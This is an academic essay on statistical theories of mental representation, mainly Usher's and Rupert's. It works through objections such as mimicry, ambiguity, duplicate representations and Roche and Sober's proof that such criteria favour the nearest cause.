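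Isaac instead follows the philosopher Brian Skyrms and keeps the whole list of pointwise scores. On this view, smoke means fire, but also danger and poor visibility, and it counts against a thunderstorm. Isaac offers this as an account of what natural signs mean. Determining reference requires choosing from the list, and Usher chooses the item with the highest score.

### What the comparison between symbols adds

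BT1 has no counterpart to the symbol condition. Artiga and Sebastián illustrate this condition with a group of neurons, MAMMAL, that responds to all kinds of mammals. Dogs might trigger MAMMAL more reliably than anything else in the animal's surroundings, in which case the item condition alone would favour dogs as its referent. But if the animal also has a group of neurons called DOG, a dog is more likely to be present when DOG fires than when MAMMAL fires, so MAMMAL doesn't represent dogs.

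The symbol condition rules out the wrong referent but doesn't supply a better one. Suppose our imaginary subject also has a symbol *m*, which occurs in 99 of the 100 encounters with horses, 270 of the 300 with cows and no other encounters. We would probably say that *m* refers to livestock. Horses meet the item condition because they have the highest rate for *m*, 0.99, but they fail the symbol condition because P(horse|*m*) is only 99/369, or 0.27, while P(horse|*t*) is 0.73. Cows fail the item condition because their rate is 0.90, and "horses or cows" fails it with a rate of 0.92. If both conditions are necessary, *m* refers to none of these.

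Usher's 2004 summary also allows a looser reading. He explains which probability to use when comparing items and which to use when comparing symbols, and the first comparison might settle what *m* refers to while the second settles which symbol is best for horses. On that reading *m* refers to horses, which also seems wrong. Rupert could do better here, since he might count 0.99 and 0.90 as roughly equal and say that *m* refers to both kinds. The stricter reading has another problem, because two symbols can't both be the best one for the same item.

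### Frequent false alarms

Critics of statistical theories often point to symbols that are usually wrong. A vulnerable animal may token "danger" many times a day although real danger is rare, and a theory that matched symbols to their most frequent causes would imply that "danger" refers to something harmless. Usher's answer is to compare how probable the symbol is given each item.

Suppose the imaginary subject meets 900 cows instead of 300 and reacts to each kind of animal as before.

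| Encounters with | Number | Occasions on which *t* occurs | World-to-head rate | Head-to-world rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Cows | 900 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Other things | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cows now cause most of the tokens of *t*, and Lloyd's criterion would favour them over horses. Usher's theory still strongly favours horses, with 2.91 bits against −0.09 for cows. The symbol condition sets no minimum for P(horse|*t*), so the fall from 0.73 to 0.47 matters only if another of the subject's symbols gives a horse a probability above 0.47.

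Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, proves a general version of this result for a bird that divides the world into cats and everything else. Let *x* be the probability that the bird tokens "cat" when a cat is present, *y* the probability that it does so when no cat is present, and *a* the proportion of encounters that are with cats. Then

P("cat") = *ax* + (1 − *a*)*y*.

Without the logarithm, the score for cats is *x*/P("cat") and the score for non-cats is *y*/P("cat"). The symbol therefore refers to cats whenever *x* is greater than *y*, however rare cats are. For example, if *x* is 0.95, *y* is 0.60 and one encounter in a hundred is with a cat, the symbol still refers to cats even though about 98 percent of the bird's "cat" tokens are false alarms.

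The proof compares cats with all non-cats taken together, so *y* is an average. Even if *y* is far below *x*, one kind of non-cat, such as foxes, could trigger the symbol more reliably than cats do. Usher's method prevents errors from changing what the symbol refers to when they are frequent because their cause is common, but not when the wrong thing triggers the symbol more reliably than the right one.

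This treatment of error also separates Usher from teleosemantics, the family of theories that say a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to signal. As he reads them, these theories explain misrepresentation as a malfunction, whereas he thinks mistakes are a normal product of noisy brains that sort things by probability. He adds that noise sometimes improves performance, especially when an animal has to respond quickly.

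### Current dispositions instead of a causal record

Rupert's success rates summarise what has happened to a subject, while Usher's probabilities describe the subject's dispositions, or how the subject would respond to an item if it were present. On Usher's theory, a kind the subject has never met can therefore belong to a symbol's extension, and can even rank above kinds the subject has met. If the subject has never met a mule but would token *t* in front of 90 percent of them, mules have a success rate of 0 on Rupert's theory but rank above horses under Usher's item condition.

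The philosopher Ruth Millikan objected that nobody could count all the merely possible situations that such dispositions involve. Usher replies that we need only know which candidate would trigger *t* more reliably, such as whether horses would do so more reliably than cows. In practice, he says, neuroscientists measure responses in a neutral context and assume that the situations favouring one candidate balance those favouring another.

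The choice of context can determine the result. The 30 cows that caused *t* were the only ones the subject met at dusk, so P(*t*|cow) is 0.10 for the original mixture of daylight and dusk but 1.00 for dusk alone. P(*t*|horse) at dusk could at most equal that. Usher's assumption that contexts balance is reasonable in a laboratory, where experimenters can vary the lighting, but it is harder to say what mixture of light would be neutral for an animal in a field.

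Usher also doesn't limit the candidates to natural kinds, so "cows at dusk" is one of them, and the symbol condition doesn't exclude it. Suppose the subject has another symbol that occurs in the presence of most cows in daylight but never at dusk. The probability that a cow at dusk is present is 30/110, or 0.27, given *t*, and zero given the other symbol. "Cows at dusk" therefore passes both conditions unless something about the choice of context rules it out.

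Usher argues for dispositions partly by criticizing Dan Ryder's SINBAD theory in a 2004 comment. On Ryder's theory, cells in the cortex learn to respond to the sources of correlated properties, and they represent those sources because evolution gave the cells the function of making reliable predictions. Usher points out that a cell that learned to respond to one kind could have learned to respond to another, and predicted just as reliably, if its initial connections had been different. The evolved function is the same either way, so it can't explain why the cell represents one kind and not the other.

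He also appeals to an experiment in *Categorical Representation of Visual Stimuli in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (2001), in which Freedman and colleagues trained two monkeys to classify computer-generated animals as cats or dogs. The images were blends of three cats and three dogs, and the monkeys were correct about 90 percent of the time even when a blend was 60 percent cat and 40 percent dog. Of 253 neurons in the prefrontal cortex that responded during the task, 82 distinguished the two categories. The team then retrained one monkey to sort the same images into three new classes, each built around one cat and one dog.

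After the retraining, Freedman and colleagues recorded from 103 neurons while the monkey remembered an image and waited for the next one. They divided the differences in activity between categories by the differences within categories, so a ratio of 1 means no sensitivity to the category. The ratio for cats and dogs was 0.96, down from 1.57 on the same test before retraining. The ratio for the new classes was 1.51.

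Usher describes these results as showing neurons that first responded to cats and later to animals with long legs. He argues that under a theory based on history, such a cell should probably still represent cats, whereas under his own theory it represents the animals it responds to now. His description goes beyond the experiment, in which none of the new classes consisted of animals with long legs. The team also recorded from the same places in the cortex without showing that it had found the same cells, so the results support a change in what the neurons of that region respond to, but the switch in a single cell is Usher's extrapolation.

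If such a cell exists, it also distinguishes Usher's theory from Rupert's. Suppose it fired at 900 of the first 1,000 cats and at 40 of the 100 cats that the monkey saw after retraining. The overall success rate for cats would still be 940/1,100, or 0.85, although the rate since retraining would be only 0.40. Rupert's measure would take a long time to reflect the change.

### Swampman and Twin Earth

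Philosophers use the imaginary case of Swampman to test whether content depends on history. Swampman is a creature that forms by accident from molecules in a swamp, with a body and brain just like a human's. Some defenders of teleosemantics accept that it has no beliefs or desires, because it has no evolutionary history. Usher disagrees, and holds that if Swampman can identify water as well as we can, it means by "water" what we mean. BT1 gives the same result as the historical theories, because nothing has yet caused any symbol in Swampman, so every success rate is 0 and none of its symbols has a referent.

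Twin Earth is an imaginary planet where a liquid with a different chemical structure looks and behaves just like water. The usual view is that "water" means something different there than it does on Earth. Rupert's calculation gives the same result if BT1 applies to the symbol, since only one of the liquids has ever caused the symbol on each planet. Usher thinks that both groups mean the same thing, because "water" has a blended content for each of them that includes both liquids, just as someone who knows little about trees may have one representation for beeches and elms. He asks us to imagine that water in Europe and water in America differ in some particle that affects none of their properties. He argues that, on the usual view, Europeans and Americans would then have no content in common.

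The argument has some force, but a drawback of Usher's verdict is that a traveller from Earth who tokened "water" beside a lake on Twin Earth would make no mistake. The verdict also fits poorly with his two conditions. If the two liquids are indistinguishable, neither has a higher P(*t*|*K*) than the other, so a strict item condition excludes both. To include them, Usher counts everything indistinguishable that can cause "water" more than it causes other symbols. Read literally, this compares symbols while conditioning on the item, a combination he tells us to avoid.

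### Eliasmith's related theory

Eliasmith developed a very similar theory at about the same time, and his dissertation cites Usher's paper, which was then unpublished. In his theory, neural responses represent the set of causes on which they depend most strongly "under all stimulus conditions", as measured by mutual information. The referent of a single response is the cause it depends on most under the conditions at that moment. An error occurs when the referent differs from what the response represents. For example, H1, a neuron in the blowfly's visual system, responds mainly to horizontal motion. If an experimenter makes it fire with a quick series of stationary flashes, the flashes are the referent on that occasion, but the response still means that something is moving. Eliasmith (2005) makes content depend also on the neural decoders that determine how the brain transforms a response,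 and adds a rule that excludes some internal causes as referents.

Eliasmith can reply to "cows at dusk" without relying on natural kinds because he refers to all stimulus conditions. The description already specifies the lighting, so we can't measure how strongly *t* depends on cows at dusk under all conditions. He suggests that stimulus conditions are physical variables, such as distance and illumination, that can change while the animal stays the same. This seems a good reason to exclude dusk, but it doesn't exclude adult horses, because being an adult is a property of the horse. Their 3.11 bits are still higher than the 2.86 for horses in general.

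## Frequent error, ambiguity and duplicate representations

Both theories allow a symbol to be wrong most of the time, as long as the right thing triggers it more reliably than anything else does. Mimicry can violate that condition. The harmless dronefly *Eristalis tenax* looks and flies like the honeybee *Apis mellifera*, so predators mistake it for a bee and leave it alone. Artiga and Sebastián argue that the statistical theories cannot account for this mistake.

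### Bees and droneflies

Suppose a predator has an inner state *t* that stops it from attacking, and that we would naturally take to mean "bee". In Artiga and Sebastián's example, bees and droneflies each trigger the state 60 percent of the time, and 40 percent of the insects are bees. Over 1,000 encounters, this gives:

| Encounters with | Number | Occasions on which *t* occurs | World-to-head rate | Head-to-world rate |
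|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Droneflies | 600 | 360 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If *t* means "bee", 360 of its 600 occurrences are mistakes. Artiga and Sebastián are right to conclude that Usher's theory cannot accommodate the case, but only because bees and droneflies have the same world-to-head rate. If droneflies triggered *t* only 55 percent of the time, bees would meet the item condition, even though 330 of the 570 occurrences would still be mistakes.

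When bees and droneflies tie, a strict item condition leaves *t* with no referent. Rupert's rule for kinds with roughly equal success rates makes *t* refer to bees and droneflies together, so the predator never errs. Usher may have to agree, since he gives "water" a blended content that covers any liquid we can't tell from water.

Artiga and Sebastián explain how the mimic could even come to trigger the state more often than the bee does. As droneflies multiply, fewer of the insects that look like bees can sting, so predators may benefit from taking the risk and attacking. Bees then get less protection from their appearance and could evolve to look less like typical bees. If the rates became 0.60 for bees and 0.70 for droneflies, *t* would refer to droneflies on Rupert's theory, and on Usher's too unless the predator had a better sign of droneflies. The predator's use of *t* would then be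 correct when a dronefly triggered it and an error when a bee did.

A defender could accept that the predator's state means "dronefly". Artiga and Sebastián object that the predator's behaviour would then make no sense, because droneflies are harmless food and it would have no reason to hold back. A state that meant "bee" or "dangerous animal" would explain why it does. In *Representation and Mental Representation*, Rupert holds that theorists may stipulate what fixes content and should judge the result by how well the science that uses it explains behaviour. By that standard, a clash with intuition doesn't count for much, but Artiga and Sebastián's objection does count because it is about explaining behaviour.

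The defender might explain the behaviour without mentioning what *t* means. Perhaps bees stung the predator when it was young, and the stings linked *t* to avoidance. This seems a good explanation, but it gives bees a special role that the success rates don't reflect. Fred Dretske's 1988 theory, which Rupert describes in the same work, uses such a role to determine what a state represents, namely whatever made the resulting behaviour successful while the animal was learning it. On that theory, *t* would presumably represent bees, however often droneflies triggered it.

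Another reply is that *t* means "bee-looking thing". Artiga and Sebastián think this is plausible at most for simple predators. People can think about bees, and where droneflies are common they may apply the concept mostly to droneflies. The human case is weaker against Rupert because BT1 doesn't apply to an adult whose intentions help settle what "bee" refers to. Usher's abstract for *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* likewise limits his scheme to "primitive conceptual representations". The difficulty remains for animals and perhaps for very young children, whose symbols both theories are supposed to cover.

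### When population sizes matter

Artiga and Sebastián also object more broadly that these theories make a representation's content depend on how common things are, which would mean that we could change what a frog's state represents just by killing some bees.

This is not true of the item condition if all bees trigger *t* at the same rate, because that rate stays at 0.60 no matter how many bees die.

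The symbol condition compares head-to-world rates, which do depend on population sizes. Suppose the predator has another state, *u*, which wasps sometimes trigger:

| Kind | Number | Rate for *t* | Rate for *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 400 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Droneflies | 600 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Wasps | 400 | 0 | 0.50 |

Bees are the best trigger of both states. P(bee|*t*) is 240/540, or 0.44, and P(bee|*u*) is 240/440, or 0.55, so *u* represents bees and *t* does not. If 300 bees die, the probabilities fall to 0.17 and 0.23, but the probability is still higher for *u*. The odds that a bee is present, given a state, are the number of bees that trigger it divided by the number of other things that do. Losing bees reduces those odds by the same factor for every state, so it can't change their order.

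The loss of droneflies can change which representation refers to bees. If 400 droneflies die, P(bee|*t*) rises to 240/340, or 0.71, while P(bee|*u*) stays at 0.55. Now *t* represents bees and *u* doesn't, although the predator responds to each kind of insect as before. The charge therefore succeeds against the symbol condition when the insects that die are droneflies.

Killing bees can still affect the item condition's result if some bees trigger *t* more reliably than others, just as the mix of tigers and whales mattered for "mammal". Suppose bright bees trigger *t* 90 percent of the time, dull bees 10 percent and droneflies 30 percent. If half the bees are bright, the rate for bees is 0.50, which is higher than the rate for droneflies. If a disease kills mainly bright bees, until only a tenth of the survivors are bright, the rate for bees falls to 0.18 and droneflies have the higher rate.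 On Rupert's theory, a predator born after the disease would therefore have a symbol for droneflies where its parents had one for bees. The parents' symbols would change more slowly, if at all, because their success rates include earlier encounters. Usher's item condition, which isn't limited to natural kinds, ranks bright bees first both before and after the disease.

### Payoffs and the choice of a mate

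A different doubt comes from Godfrey-Smith's point in *Signal, Decision, Action* (1991) that the more useful direction of reliability depends on how much an animal's mistakes harm it. Godfrey-Smith later called the head-to-world direction "Cartesian" and the world-to-head direction "Jamesian". Nanay (2023) uses these names in *The selective advantage of representing correctly* and illustrates the trade-off with two mice. Mouse A runs from anything that approaches, even the shadow of a plane, while Mouse B runs only from something that smells like a cat and has visible whiskers.

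Suppose 1,000 things approach each mouse, and ten of them are cats. Mouse B runs from eight of the cats and from two other things.

| | Mouse A | Mouse B |
|---|---|---|
| Times the mouse runs | 1,000 | 10 |
| Cats missed | 0 | 2 |
| World-to-head rate for cats | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Head-to-world rate for cats | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Cost, at 1 per run and 1,000 per missed cat | 1,000 | 2,010 |
| Cost, at 5 per run and 1,000 per missed cat | 5,000 | 2,050 |

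Mouse A does better when running uses little energy, even though 99 percent of its alarms are false. Mouse B does better when food is scarce and running uses a lot of energy. According to Godfrey-Smith, an animal should weight the two forms of reliability equally only if the possible gains and losses are symmetrical. He suggests that a symbol refers to the kind that the animal responds to with the best mixture of both forms of reliability, given the history in which the symbol arose.

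The argument shows which detectors are worth having, but it doesn't follow that the more useful kind of reliability also determines reference. A defender of either statistical theory can treat usefulness and reference as separate questions. Mouse A is still a problem for both theories, though. Its alarm goes off for every approaching cat and every approaching shadow, so cats trigger it at no higher rate than anything else that approaches. Nanay calls the alarm a cat-indicator, which seems natural, but neither theory can single out cats as its referent. Usher's treatment of the animal that often tokens "danger" doesn't help, because it requires real danger to trigger the symbol more reliably than harmless things do.

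Rupert thinks most of Godfrey-Smith's criticism doesn't apply to BT1, because it was aimed at head-to-world theories such as Dretske's. But he adapts one of Godfrey-Smith's examples to test BT1. In a hypothetical species, females are seriously harmed if they become pregnant by a male of another species, so a female needs to be nearly certain that a male is of her own species when she tokens "male conspecific". Suitable males are so plentiful that she can overlook or misidentify nine out of ten of them and still breed in time. She therefore needs high head-to-world reliability but little world-to-head reliability.

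Rupert replies that "male conspecific" may be a compound of "male" and "my species", in which case BT1 doesn't apply to it. He also points out that a success rate of 0.1 for males of the female's own species would be enough for the representation to refer to them, as long as every other kind had a lower rate.

The comparison can go wrong if another kind has a higher rate, so Rupert adds a third species. Its males attract the females and trigger their symbol "male conspecific" more often than the females' own males do. Mating with them produces no young but is almost harmless. BT1 implies that the symbol refers to males of the third species. Rupert says the right extension is unclear, since the females still have offspring, and he asks for an argument that it should be their own males. He doesn't treat the case as a refutation.

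Artiga and Sebastián read this as a sign that he would accept the surprising extension, and they supply the argument he asks for. They argue that unless the symbol represented males of the females' own species, it would be hard to explain the females' behaviour, or why they have a mechanism for choosing mates at all. This is a good reason to think that the mechanism is *for* finding such males, but it may not settle what the symbol refers to. That depends on whether a theory of reference should explain how a mechanism originated or only how it works now, and Rupert prefers the second.

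More generally, he objects that Godfrey-Smith's calculations fit people badly. The calculations require a symbol to produce a certain action automatically, because otherwise nobody could assign a cost or benefit to the symbol itself. A frog may respond this way, but a person who thinks of a horse can do many things or nothing. People also rarely know all the payoffs, and even when they do, they don't always act rationally.

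The obvious answer is that BT1 covers an infant's most basic symbols, which may be closer to a frog's than to an adult's. Rupert responds, following the philosopher Kathleen Akins, that the immediate products of the senses don't detect kinds of things in the environment. Reflexes might then depend on these products, while even the infant's "object" symbol belongs to a later stage of processing. He adds that BT1 would be justified if it supplied the basic extensions for a larger theory that explained human behaviour well. This reply is hard to assess because the larger theory needs further principles, starting with BT2, which his paper leaves for later.

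### One state with two referents

Some representations seem to have more than one referent. Artiga and Sebastián give an example from colour vision. They assume that colours are surface reflectances, or how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength. The human eye has three types of cone cell, and each responds to the total energy it receives across a broad range of wavelengths, so different mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same response. Colours that differ physically but have the same effect on the visual system are called metamers.

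Suppose two metamers, *C*1 and *C*2, produce the same state *r* of the visual cortex. The natural view is that *r* represents both. But if P(*r*|*C*1) is 0.90 and P(*r*|*C*2) is 0.89, perhaps because the surfaces match in daylight but differ slightly under some lamps, the item condition allows *r* to represent only *C*1. Anyone who looks at a *C*2 surface and tokens *r* is then mistaken, even if *C*2 is the most common colour after *C*1. An exact tie would leave *r* with no referent.

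Rupert's tie rule gives the natural result in the colour case if reflectances count as natural kinds, because 0.90 and 0.89 are roughly equal. But the same rule makes the predator's state refer to droneflies as well as bees. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that the rule cannot distinguish an ambiguous representation from a systematic mistake. A purely statistical repair would be hard to find, since both cases could have identical success rates. The relevant difference seems to be that bees sting and droneflies don't, while nothing comparable separates the two colours.

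The tie rule also excludes some cases of ambiguity. Suppose a child has one symbol for jade and notices jadeite 90 percent of the time but nephrite, which looks duller to the child, only 50 percent. We might still want to say that the symbol covers both minerals, but the rates are too far apart for the rule to apply.

### Two states with one referent

The converse problem arises when two states represent the same thing. According to the intersensory redundancy hypothesis in developmental psychology, infants attend and learn better when two senses give them the same information. For example, both seeing and hearing a moving object should help an infant perceive its path as continuous when it passes behind a screen. Artiga and Sebastián suppose that one network in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex both represent this path.

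Usher's item condition allows a visual and an auditory state to represent the same path, since the path could be the best trigger of both networks, but the symbol condition does not. If the probability that the object is on that path is 0.80 given the visual state and 0.75 given the auditory one, only the visual state can represent the path. If the two probabilities are equal, neither can. Artiga and Sebastián object that a theory of content shouldn't make a coherent psychological hypothesis false by definition, because experiments should decide whether it is true.

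Relaxing the symbol condition to admit states that are roughly as good as the best would let both networks represent the path, but it would weaken the condition's main use, stopping MAMMAL from representing dogs. Suppose 95 of every 100 mammals in an animal's surroundings are dogs. P(dog|MAMMAL) would then be about 0.95, and if P(dog|DOG) were 0.97, MAMMAL would meet the relaxed condition. If dogs were also the best trigger of MAMMAL, MAMMAL would represent dogs.

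A different reading of Usher avoids the problem. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, note that his 2001 paper distinguishes an "external scheme", which uses the item condition, from an "internal scheme", which uses the symbol condition. He may have meant the two schemes to determine separate types of content. The visual and auditory states could then have the same external content, although only one would be the best sign of the path. Sebastián and Artiga think the combined conditions capture his view better. If they are wrong, the duplicates are not a problem, but the symbol condition can no longer prevent MAMMAL from having dogs as its external content.

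Rupert doesn't need his tie rule for duplicates, because BT1 never compares one symbol with another. A path is probably not a natural kind, so BT1 may not apply to the infant's networks. But if a subject has one symbol that occurs at the sight of horses and another that occurs at the sound of them, both can refer to horses under BT1.

### Why a state counts as a representation

All these cases assume that the state represents something. Artiga and Sebastián distinguish the semantic question of why a state represents one thing and not another from the "metasemantic" question of why it is a representation at all. They compare this with consciousness, where explaining why someone experiences blue and not red would not explain why the person has any experience.

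Neither BT1 nor Usher's two conditions answer the metasemantic question, and statistical relations alone probably can't, since almost everything has them. Strong sunlight, for example, is more likely than anything else to cause sunburn, and sunburn may be a better sign of recent strong sunlight than any other state of the body. Sunburn could therefore meet both of Usher's conditions, but few people would say that red skin represents the sun, or that it misrepresents when a sunlamp causes the burn.

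This is a gap in the theories more than an error. BT1 assumes that something else has already identified the symbols in a language of thought. A theory of reference may reasonably start there, but it then explains less about what representation is than it may seem to.

Rupert later tried to fill part of the gap. He accepts that causal and statistical relations are everywhere and takes no position on whether everything that has them is a representation. He asks only what makes a state a *mental* representation, and gives three conditions:

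- The state belongs to a system whose interacting parts explain intelligent behaviour.
- It helps to guide that behaviour partly through its representation-like capacities, for example by making a difference to behaviour towards the very things that the theory of content assigns to it.
- It has this role because of distinctively cognitive processes. One of his examples is backpropagation, a method of training neural networks that uses their errors to adjust the connections inside them.

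Sunburn fails these conditions because it plays no such part in a system that produces intelligent behaviour. But the conditions go beyond statistics, as Artiga and Sebastián said any adequate answer would have to. They also don't change what the predator's state refers to, because the state makes the predator avoid both droneflies and bees, and so guides its behaviour towards one as much as the other.

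## Why both criteria favour the nearest cause

In the bee and dronefly case, a defender could say the predator's state means "bee-looking thing". Artiga and Sebastián think statistical theories produce results like this far more often than their defenders would want. Their main example is the fusiform face area, a brain region that scientists usually take to represent faces.

Suppose that a network of neurons in this area fires strongly when a person sees a face, and that when it fires, a face is more likely to be present than anything else. This seems to be good evidence that the network represents faces. But some neurons in the thalamus, which passes signals from the eyes to the cortex, are also active whenever a face is in view. Artiga and Sebastián argue that if the network depends strongly on faces, it will normally depend even more strongly on those neurons. The theories would then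 imply that the network represents activity in the thalamus rather than faces.

Excluding brain states from the candidates might not be enough. People usually identify faces by detecting things that look like faces, so the network's tie to things that look like faces should be at least as strong as its tie to faces. People detect things that look like faces by detecting certain features, so the network's tie to those features should be stronger still. We can repeat this reasoning until we reach the last event before the network fires.

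Artiga and Sebastián see this as a drawback of how Rupert and Usher solve a different problem. On a naive theory, a state represents everything that it makes more probable. Activity in the light-sensitive cells of the eye makes it more probable that light is striking the retina, but also that the sun is out, that the person is awake and that the shops are open. Rupert and Usher avoid having so many referents by choosing only the candidate most strongly linked to the representation, which tends to be something close to it.

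The theories are meant to derive what a state represents from its statistical ties, so we cannot assume that the network represents faces and infer that its tie to faces is stronger than its tie to face-looking things. But the word "normally" does leave a gap in the argument that the theories favour the nearest cause. Artiga and Sebastián give no argument for the claim that the nearer tie is stronger, as Roche and Sober point out before supplying a proof.

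### What the proof assumes

Roche and Sober consider a causal chain with three links before *t*, such as the open gate, the horse and the retinal image. They make two assumptions about the probabilities:

- Each link raises the probability of every later event in the chain, including *t*.
- Each link screens off the earlier links from the later events. For example, once we know whether the image is present, learning whether a horse is there makes no further difference to the probability of *t*.

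Both assumptions are plausible for a simple chain. Causes usually make their effects more likely, and if the horse affects *t* only through the image, it shouldn't matter whether a horse or a good photograph produced that image.

The test is very lenient. A theory can handle the distality problem, in Roche and Sober's sense, if at least one probability distribution, realistic or not, satisfies both assumptions and the theory implies that, on that distribution, *t* refers to the horse and not to the gate or the image. Roche and Sober therefore regard failure as "a death blow" to a theory and success as only "a minor victory".

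We can add such a chain to the imaginary subject's 1,000 encounters. Suppose 88 of the 100 horses and 33 of the 300 cows produced a horse-like image. The symbol *t* occurred with 80 of the 88 images from horses and 30 of the 33 from cows, which is ten elevenths in both cases, and never without the image. The image therefore screens off the horse. Suppose also that the gate was open in half of the encounters with horses and a third of the others, and that this did not affect how often a horse or a cow produced the image or *t*.

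| Link in the chain | Encounters | Occasions on which *t* occurs | World-to-head rate | Head-to-world rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open gate | 350 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Horse | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Horse-like image | 121 | 110 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

### Why the image always has the higher rate

The world-to-head rate in this table rises at each step towards *t*. To see why it must, we can divide the encounters with horses into those that include the image and those that don't:

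P(*t*|horse) = P(image|horse) × P(*t*|horse and image) + P(no image|horse) × P(*t*|horse and no image)

Because the image screens off the horse, we can drop "horse" from the two probabilities of *t* on the right:

P(*t*|horse) = P(image|horse) × P(*t*|image) + P(no image|horse) × P(*t*|no image)

0.80 = 0.88 × 0.909 + 0.12 × 0

The rate for horses is therefore a weighted average of two other rates, P(*t*|image) and P(*t*|no image). P(*t*|image) is the larger of them, since the image makes *t* more likely. An average is always below the larger number unless all the weight falls on it, which here would require every horse to produce the image. As long as some horses don't,

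P(*t*|horse) < P(*t*|image).

Roche and Sober reach the same inequality through an identity that also gives the size of the difference:

P(*t*|horse) − P(*t*) = [P(*t*|image) − P(*t*)] × [P(image|horse) − P(image)] / [1 − P(image)]

The left side is the amount by which a horse raises the probability of *t*, which is 0.69 for our subject. The first bracket on the right is the amount by which the image raises it, 0.80. The fraction, about 0.86, depends on how reliably horses produce the image. If some horses fail to produce it, the fraction is less than 1, so a horse raises the probability of *t* by less than the image does.

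The same argument applies to the open gate and to states inside the head. If a later brain state screens off the retinal image, that state has a higher rate than the image. The ranking therefore favours whatever happens just before *t*, as Artiga and Sebastián suspected.

This defeats Rupert's measure if we remove his restriction to natural kinds, so that retinal images are candidates alongside horses. It also defeats Usher's item condition, which ranks candidates in the same way. Adding the symbol condition doesn't help, because a horse must satisfy both conditions to be the referent and it always fails the item condition. If *t* is a better sign of the image than any other symbol is, the two conditions together make *t* refer to the image. Otherwise, *t* has no referent in this chain.

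The theorem orders the rates but doesn't determine how far apart they are. If 99 of every 100 horses produced the image, the two rates would be almost equal. Rupert requires the winner's rate to be significantly higher, so he might have to apply his tie rule, which would make *t* refer to horses and images together rather than to horses alone. If every horse produced the image, the rates would be exactly equal, and Usher's strict comparison would leave *t* without a referent.

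The theorem shows only what certain criteria imply, not that *t* refers to the image. Most people would take the result as a reason to reject or restrict the criteria. The theorem also doesn't apply to a theory that has an independent reason to exclude the image as a candidate.

### The same result for evidence

In *Dwindling Confirmation*, Roche and Shogenji prove a more general theorem, that evidence gives weaker support at each step of a chain in which it bears on each claim only through the one before. For example, suppose that Smith's testimony supports the claim that a miracle occurred, and that the miracle would support the existence of God. If the testimony bears on God's existence only through the miracle, it supports God's existence less strongly than it supports the miracle.

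Philosophers disagree about how to measure support, but this result holds for all thirteen measures that Roche and Shogenji consider. It depends only on a principle that all these measures satisfy. Under this principle, evidence supports one hypothesis more than another if it is more likely when the first is true than when the second is true, and less likely when the first is false than when the second is false.

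An occurrence of *t* is evidence about the links in its causal chain. Its probability is 0.91 when the image is present and 0 when it is absent, compared with 0.80 when a horse is present and 0.03 when one is absent. It is therefore stronger evidence for the image than for the horse. If a theory made *t* refer to whatever *t* best supports, on any of these measures, *t* would also refer to the image.

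Screening off is essential to this result. Suppose a card drawn from an ordinary pack is a jack, queen or king of any suit, or the ace of hearts. Learning this raises the probability that the card is a heart only from 1/4 to 4/13, but it raises the probability that the card is a king, a queen or the ace of hearts from 9/52 to 9/13. The three propositions form a chain of support, because being a heart also makes the card more likely to be a king, a queen or the ace of hearts. But the evidence supports that last proposition directly, not only through the card's being a heart, so support grows along the chain.

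### The trade-off with the disjunction problem

The head-to-world rate behaves differently. In the table above it also favours the image, but this doesn't always happen. Roche and Sober give a distribution that satisfies both of their assumptions and has these rates:

| Link in the chain | World-to-head rate | Head-to-world rate |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest cause | 0.421 | 0.637 |
| Middle cause | 0.636 | 0.676 |
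| Nearest cause | 0.993 | 0.632 |

If the middle cause is a horse and the nearest cause is the image, *t* refers to horses on a theory that uses the highest head-to-world rate, but to the image on one that uses the highest world-to-head rate. By Bayes' theorem, a candidate's head-to-world rate also depends on how common the candidate is, so a common candidate can have the highest head-to-world rate despite a lower world-to-head rate. In this distribution, the middle cause is present on about 25 percent of occasions and the nearest cause on only 15 percent.

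Horses have a higher head-to-world rate than the image whenever tokens of *t* with a horse but no image outnumber tokens with the image but no horse. In Roche and Sober's distribution, the nearest cause never occurs without the middle one, so there are no tokens of the second kind. About 4 percent of all tokens occur with the middle cause but without the nearest one, and these tokens give the middle cause the higher rate. Yet when the nearest cause is absent, *t* is equally likely whether or not the middle cause is present. The middle cause has that advantage because it happens to be present when something else produces *t*, which seems a poor reason to make it the referent.

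The same preference for common candidates lets "horses or cows" beat "horses", as in Fodor's argument. A theory can avoid this by dropping that preference, but then it selects the nearest cause.

One way to do so is to subtract each candidate's own probability and compare the increases, P(*K*|*t*) − P(*K*). In Roche and Sober's distribution the increase is 0.48 for the nearest cause and 0.42 for the middle one, and they prove that the nearest cause always has the larger increase. For our subject, the increase is 0.63 for horses and 0.60 for "horses or cows", so this measure favours horses. But when two kinds exclude each other, the increase for the disjunction is the sum of the increases for its parts, so "horses or cows" has the smaller increase only because *t* makes a cow slightly less likely. If just six more cows had caused *t*, the disjunction would have had the larger increase, 0.60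 against 0.59 for horses.

### Seven theories and their combinations

Roche and Sober apply their tests to eight simple theories, two of which are equivalent. On each theory, *t* refers to *K* if and only if a single condition holds. As with distality, a theory can handle the disjunction problem if it gives the right answer on at least one distribution. Here *X* and *Y* exclude each other, and each sometimes occurs with *t*. The right answer is *X*, not *Y* or "*X* or *Y*".

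| Condition for *t* to refer to *K* | Disjunction problem | Distality problem |
|---|---|---|
| *t* makes *K* certain | Fails | Fails |
| *K* makes *t* certain | Can handle | Fails |
| *t* and *K* raise each other's probability | Can handle | Fails |
| *K* has the highest head-to-world rate | Fails | Can handle |
| *K* has the highest world-to-head rate | Can handle | Fails |
| *t* raises the probability of *K* by the largest amount | Can handle | Fails |
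| *K* raises the probability of *t* by the largest amount | Can handle | Fails |

The failures in the right-hand column have slightly different reasons. A horse can't make *t* certain, because its world-to-head rate is always lower than the image's. If *t* made a horse certain, it would also make the image certain, so *t* would refer to both. Since every link in the chain raises the probability of *t*, a theory that requires only an increase makes *t* refer to the gate, the horse and the image.

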